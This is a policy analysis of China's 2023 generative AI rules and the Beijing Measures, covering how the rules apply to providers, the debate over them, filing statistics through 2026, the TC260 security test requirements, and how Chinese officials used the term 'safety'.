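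Politics may still have affected the timing of the rules. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, point out that they appeared a day after Premier Li Qiang publicly encouraged the large technology companies.

### One model in three settings

If a Beijing laboratory trains a large model that only its own researchers test, Article 2 exempts the work from the Measures. The laboratory must still obey privacy and copyright law. It would also be wise to keep records of its training data, because if the laboratory later becomes a provider, Article 7 will apply to how it trained the model, and retraining would be expensive.

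The laboratory then supplies the model to an insurance company, whose staff use it to summarise claims. Duan and colleagues read Article 2 as exempting companies that use generative AI internally, so the insurer has no duties under the Interim Measures. The laboratory's position is less certain. Cooley's *China Issues Measures On Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) warns that the Measures never define "the public", which might include business customers, and Article 22 counts supplying a model through a programmable interface as providing a service. The more natural reading seems to be that the laboratory is exempt as long as only the insurer's employees see the output. If the insurer put the model into an app for its policyholders, the insurer would itself be serving the public.

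Finally, the laboratory opens a chatbot to the public. All the duties on content, training data, privacy, minors, labels and complaints now apply. The laboratory almost certainly also needs a security assessment and a filing, because a general chatbot can discuss politics with any user. The city offered guidance on both.

The text is less clear about when the laboratory must complete these steps. The draft required the assessment before launch, but Article 17 omits that wording, and Cooley notes that the algorithm rules allow filing up to ten working days after launch. Angela Zhang nevertheless describes the assessment as a licence that a company needs to enter the market. Companies treated it that way in August 2023, waiting for official approval before opening their chatbots, so the laboratory should plan to do the same.

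### Too strict or too lenient

The April draft worried many people in the industry. Analysts expected developers to "dance with shackles on", according to Cai's *AI developers must 'learn to dance with shackles on'*. China Policy's *juggling inhibition and incentive in AI* collected objections from Chinese legal scholars and officials. Wang Bin of Nankai University argued that early rules stop an industry from maturing and that some side effects are acceptable as it develops. Zhang Ping of Peking University thought it impractical to make developers verify their training data, and wanted to settle copyright disputes with compensation afterwards. Wang Ran of Tianjin University asked why AI companies should not be allowed to profile users when most other online services did. Zan Lingxiao, a prosecutor, compared chatbots to search engines, which people can use without showing identification.

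Each of those specific complaints matches a change in the final text, but a complaint from Tian Ye, also of Tianjin University, does not. He thought "provider" was too vague because it could mean the company that built a model or one that merely put it in an app, and Article 22 still covers both.

Others thought the draft did too little. Fang Binxing, known as the father of China's Great Firewall, feared that chatbots could manipulate their users and so threaten the state. Zeng Yi, an AI ethics researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued that the technology was advancing faster than the government could manage it.

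The two camps disagreed partly about whether the government could repair harm after release. Compensation can work for copyright infringement, where the victim is known and the loss can be valued in money, but it works much less well for a false rumour that has already spread. The case for early rules is therefore stronger for public chatbots than for the use of copyrighted books in training, although the Interim Measures cover both.

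After July, the main criticism was that the CAC had conceded too much. Angela Zhang argues that the final text does little to protect the Chinese public and is mainly a way to show investors that the government wants AI to grow. In her view, the crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to 2022 and the weak economy of 2023 gave the government good reason to reassure investors. In *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand* (2023), she presents the rules as help for the industry, but warns that failing to protect citizens could harm growth in the long run and that shielding big companies from accountability could entrench them and stifle innovation.

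Zhang's argument that the law is lenient has to account for Article 17, which she says made China the only country to require a licence to launch such services. That is a strange requirement for a lenient law. She can reply that the assessment mainly protects the government's control of information, while the law covers privacy and copyright only through vague references to older laws. This fits the text fairly well, since Article 17 selects services by their influence on public opinion rather than by the harm they could do to customers.

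Li Aijun, who had also spoken at the AI forum, wrote in Huanqiu soon after publication that she saw the final text as support for the industry. Li compared Article 14 to a "safe harbour", meaning that a provider who promptly deals with illegal content escapes liability. This goes further than the text, since Article 14 does not grant immunity and Article 9 still makes the provider responsible for the output.

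### Launches and registrations since August 2023

Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the public on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the rules took effect. Several competitors, including Zhipu, opened theirs the same day. Baidu had unveiled Ernie Bot in March, so most people waited more than five months to use it. Regulation probably explains part of the wait, but Baidu may also have needed time to improve the product and secure enough chips.

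The number of approved services has grown every year since. Companies that offer their own models file with the CAC, while companies whose apps call a model filed by someone else register with the local internet regulator. This distinction partly addresses Tian's complaint.

| Date | Services filed | Apps registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
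| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Filings rose from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. The figures for 2025 come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and subtracting that year's additions gives the totals for 2024. The August figures come from Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the October figures from the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

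Beijing had 325 filed services by 28 October 2026, according to Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). That is 26 percent of the national total, down from the 30 percent the city reported in January. Beijing had 147 registered apps in January, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial* (2026), and 352 on 19 November, according to Yicai's *北京市新增106款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

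These numbers disprove the strongest fear about the rules, that they would keep Chinese chatbots off the market. They are much less useful for judging delay, because the CAC's notice doesn't give waiting times or say how many applications were rejected or withdrawn. The main evidence of delay is the opinion of two lawyers cited by Angela Zhang, Lizhi Yuan and Lei Zhu, who said the assessment required more detail than earlier ones for online services and took considerable time. Measuring the delay and expense would require application and approval dates for each service, along with the companies' spending on compliance.

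Regulation also protected Chinese companies from some competition, so a developer that spent months on an assessment did not lose its customers to OpenAI in the meantime. Zhang notes that by February 2023 the authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms. Shortly before the rules took effect, Apple removed about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. Article 20 lets the CAC have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese law, although it does not ban them outright.

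### Additions since 2023

The Interim Measures are still in force despite their name. In its notice of 20 November 2026, the CAC cited them as the basis for the filings. It also told companies to display the name and filing or registration number of the model behind each app.

Regulators have since added more specific rules. Separate measures on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, and technical standards specify what a security assessment should check. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026) also lists rules from 2026 on "human-like interactive services", such as AI companions. The first of these services appears in the CAC's figures for September and October. These additions partly support critics who found the 2023 text too thin, since regulators later saw a need for more detailed duties. They also fit the CAC's approach of starting with broad rules and adding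 to them as new products appeared.

In July 2026 the CAC published a draft revision of the Internet Information Services Measures, which the State Council issued in 2000. The draft is open for comment until 2 August and has 94 articles, with a new section on services that use AI. According to Yicai's summary, it would require companies to label AI-generated content and ban them from forcing people to use AI services and from using algorithms to disrupt public opinion. If the State Council adopts the revision, some duties on AI services will move into a regulation that ranks above the Interim Measures.

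## What safety meant at the forum and in the two policies

The city and the CAC both said they wanted AI to be 安全 (*ānquán*), which can mean "safety" or "security". In English, AI safety usually concerns accidents and misuse, while AI security concerns attacks on AI systems. The Chinese term covers both, so Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) translates it as "safety/security" where the meaning is unclear. Concordia, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI risks, also quotes the science minister, Yin Hejun, who used the word even more broadly when he wrote that "development is the greatest security".

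In 2023, a promise of "safe" AI could mean preventing a chatbot from producing illegal content or leaking personal data, making a product reliable enough for a hospital, or keeping a capable model from acting against human intentions. A government could work hard on one of these problems and do nothing about the others.

### The forum's talks on risk, law and standards

Zhu Jun was the only speaker at the AI forum whose reported subject was risk. According to Yuan, he discussed the security risks of large models and his team's work on managing them. Nobody seems to have published a fuller account of the talk.

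Later papers from Zhu's research group at Tsinghua give some idea of its interests, though they cannot show what he said in July 2023. The group worked with RealAI, whose chief executive joined the forum's roundtable, to test how well Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V resisted image-based attacks. Concordia also lists the group's study of attacks on systems in which several models work together. In both projects, the danger comes from a person tricking the model and does not depend on the model having harmful aims.

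The other two relevant talks are just as sparsely documented. Li Aijun analysed the use of training data from a legal perspective. Wei Kai, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), described progress on a system of standards for large models. CAICT is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, so Wei's subject was close to government policy. In November 2023, CAICT published a paper warning that loss of control over large models could have catastrophic results, though according to Concordia the paper gave more space to information security and false information. The paper shows that people at CAICT took loss of control seriously four months after the forum, but not that Wei raised it there.

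A week before the forum, Zhou Hongyi of 360 spoke at another conference about the weaknesses of large models. *Building secure, trusted AI* (Ma, 2023) reports that he named data security, untrustworthy content, high costs and poor knowledge of particular industries. All of these flaws would put off a business customer.

Speakers at two other Beijing events that year, the Zhongguancun Forum and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's conference, discussed more extreme risks in depth, according to *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, a summary of Concordia's first study. The AI forum may have covered them less because its purpose was to launch products and attract partners.

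### The safety clauses in the Beijing Measures

Five of the 21 Beijing Measures deal with testing and supervision. Under measure 9, the city supports benchmarks, testing tools and open platforms that evaluate large models automatically. Heide, working from the Chinese, adds that officials wanted independent non-profit organisations to develop the benchmarks. Independence matters because a developer has a reason to prefer tests that its own model passes.

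Measure 9 was less clearly about safety. Sixth Tone reported that Beijing had called for benchmarks to evaluate the safety of AI systems, but the Beijing Municipal Government's English text mentions only evaluation across several "modalities and dimensions", which would also describe a test of reasoning or image recognition.

Measures 18 to 21 come under the heading "inclusive and prudent" supervision, a common phrase in Chinese policy for giving new industries room to grow while watching for serious problems. Measure 18 allows trials of this approach in parts of the Zhongguancun demonstration zone and supports developers in using "secure and dependable" tools. The English version does not specify which rules officials could relax there or what would lead them to end a trial.

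Under measure 19, officials stay in regular contact with companies and help them with security testing, security assessment and algorithm filing. This could make products safer, since companies that get early advice can fix their data before an expensive training run. But the city was helping companies meet national requirements rather than adding its own. The later draft for Beijing's sub-centre offered financial incentives for meeting such requirements, with up to 200,000 yuan for filing a deep synthesis algorithm in addition to its bonus for registering a generative AI service.

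Measure 20 calls for clearer responsibilities for network and data security and better protection of personal data, which also concerned the CAC. Measure 21 covers research ethics and provides for a public service platform, training and reviews.

In autumn 2023 the national government went further and finalised rules requiring ethics reviews during the research and development of certain AI applications, according to Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China #4* (2023). These reviews could apply to a laboratory that the Interim Measures exempt because it offers no public service. In May 2024 Concordia could still find little information on how companies and research institutions carried out the reviews.

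### Human intent alignment

Heide found one more safety term in the Chinese documents, 人类意图对齐, or "human intent alignment". It means getting a model to do what people want. Developers usually work on this after pre-training. In one common method, people compare several of a model's answers and choose the ones they prefer, and the developer then trains the model to give answers more like the ones they chose.

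The city's English summary leaves the phrase out. Heide discusses it under safety and oversight without saying which clause it comes from. It probably belongs to measure 7, on model technology, because the English version of that measure covers methods for tuning models. Either way, the city wanted more research on alignment, but no company had to show that its model was aligned.

The city also had a commercial reason to want this research. A model that has only been pre-trained tends to continue text rather than answer questions, so every chatbot company needs some form of alignment to have a product. The same research could later help people control much more capable systems, but a city that only wanted a good rival to ChatGPT would have funded it anyway.

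Heide's reading is more hopeful. He calls intent alignment a critical pillar of safety research at some of the leading AI companies, and he thinks Beijing's documents foreshadowed a call by Xi Jinping for better AI safety governance. Concordia's later findings give him some support. By May 2024, three more local governments had issued policies on general AI or large models with some safety provisions, and China often tries out policies locally before adopting them nationally.

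The other reading is that the binding duties concerned content and data, while the rest was aspirational. Heide's conclusion is compatible with this, since he was unsure whether officials would create strong oversight.

Chinese research on the safety of advanced AI grew after the Beijing Measures. Concordia counted nearly 15 papers a month in the six months to May 2024, up from six a month in the previous seven months, and alignment was the most common subject. But ChatGPT had made alignment a popular subject in many countries, so the increase is weak evidence that Beijing's policy had an effect.

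Public funding for this research was modest. The first programme from China's national science foundation to include value alignment had a total budget of 3 million yuan, and only two of its six research directions concerned alignment or safety testing. Universities may have paid for alignment work from other budgets, but the programme's total was a hundredth of what Zhongguancun Science City later proposed to spend each year on compute subsidies.

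### The draft security requirements of October 2023

The clearest evidence about duties is the draft security requirements for generative AI that TC260, a national standards committee, published on 11 October 2023. The draft explained how a company should carry out the security assessment before filing with the regulator. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* matches most of the draft's chapters to articles of the Interim Measures, including those on training data, illegal output and minors.

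TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) lists 31 risks in five classes. Companies had to write at least 50 test questions for each risk in the first two classes and at least 20 for each risk in the other three. The last column of the table shows these minimums multiplied by the number of risks in each class.

| Class | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
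|---|---|---|---|
| Content against the Core Socialist Values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity, harmful false information | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets, unfair competition | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, invasion of privacy | 140 |
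| Failure in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in medicine or infrastructure | 40 |

Political content and discrimination account for three quarters of the 1,130 compulsory questions. A company needed at least 2,000 questions in total and could choose how to distribute the rest. Unreliable products appear only in the last class, and deception, self-replication and loss of human control are not on the list.

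For training data, a company had to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and 96 percent had to be free of all 31 risks. It also had to scan at least a tenth of the data with keywords, classifiers and similar tools, and 98 percent of that sample had to pass. To test the model's output, it had to ask the model at least 1,000 questions and judge the answers by hand, with keywords and with a classifier. At least 90 percent of the answers had to be acceptable.

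The draft also required a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 percent of a sample it was supposed to answer. The second sample had to include questions on China's political system, history and heroes, so a company could not pass by making its chatbot refuse questions on every sensitive subject.

These pass marks suit harms that are frequent and individually small. A chatbot could give 100 bad answers to 1,000 questions and still pass, which may be reasonable if the bad answers are clumsy or biased. The same allowance would make little sense when testing whether a model might copy itself to another computer, because one failure could be serious.

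The draft comes closest to intent alignment in a clause on accuracy, which requires output to "accurately respond to the intent of the user's input". Another clause requires companies to correct problems through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are also the main alignment methods. In practice, companies would therefore use these methods both to make a chatbot more helpful and to keep it within the content rules.

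The draft therefore supports the sceptical reading of the duties. It is weaker evidence of officials' private worries, because a checklist for public chatbots is not an obvious place to address loss of control. It also cannot show what the first companies had to prove, because 11 providers had completed their filings by 31 August, according to Conventus Law, nearly six weeks before TC260 published the draft.

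### How the list has changed

TC260 finished the requirements in February 2024 and added a reference to long-term risks. According to Concordia, these included deception, self-replication and the use of AI for cyberattacks or for making biological or chemical weapons. The final text included no concrete measures against these risks, but its content tests remained detailed.

Concordia does not attribute the addition to the Beijing Measures, and events closer in time could explain it better. In October 2023 China launched the Global AI Governance Initiative (*全球人工智能治理倡议*), which called for AI to become safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer. In November it signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British AI Safety Summit, where a Chinese vice-minister stressed the importance of human control. The timing makes international influence plausible but does not prove it.

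The national standards of 2025 still focused on current harms, according to Concordia's *AI Safety in China #21*. Documents without legal force had a wider scope. TC260's updated safety framework of that year included a method for grading AI risks, which regulators in each sector could adapt. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the framework might preview future technical standards and perhaps regulations. The October 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law added an article promising better risk monitoring and safety oversight, but *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the article created no binding obligations.

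In July 2026, Xi told an international AI gathering that "we must" keep improving measures "to forestall loss of control", and he called for a global governance framework based on consensus, as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research institute, compiled such statements to show that China was willing to cooperate, so its selection leans towards encouraging ones. In September, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from loss of control and from AI combined with biology. TC260 also released a third version of its framework that month.

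The 2023 texts have clearer successors in Beijing itself. The city government set up an AI safety and governance laboratory in September 2024, according to Concordia's *AI Safety in China* review of 2024. The draft measures for Zhongguancun Science City would support platforms for testing large models and for safety and ethics, much like measures 9 and 21. In 2026 Beijing created professional titles for engineers in "AI safety governance". The *北京市人工智能专业职称评价办法* defines the field as testing and managing risks in data, algorithms, models, systems, content and applications, together with ethics review.
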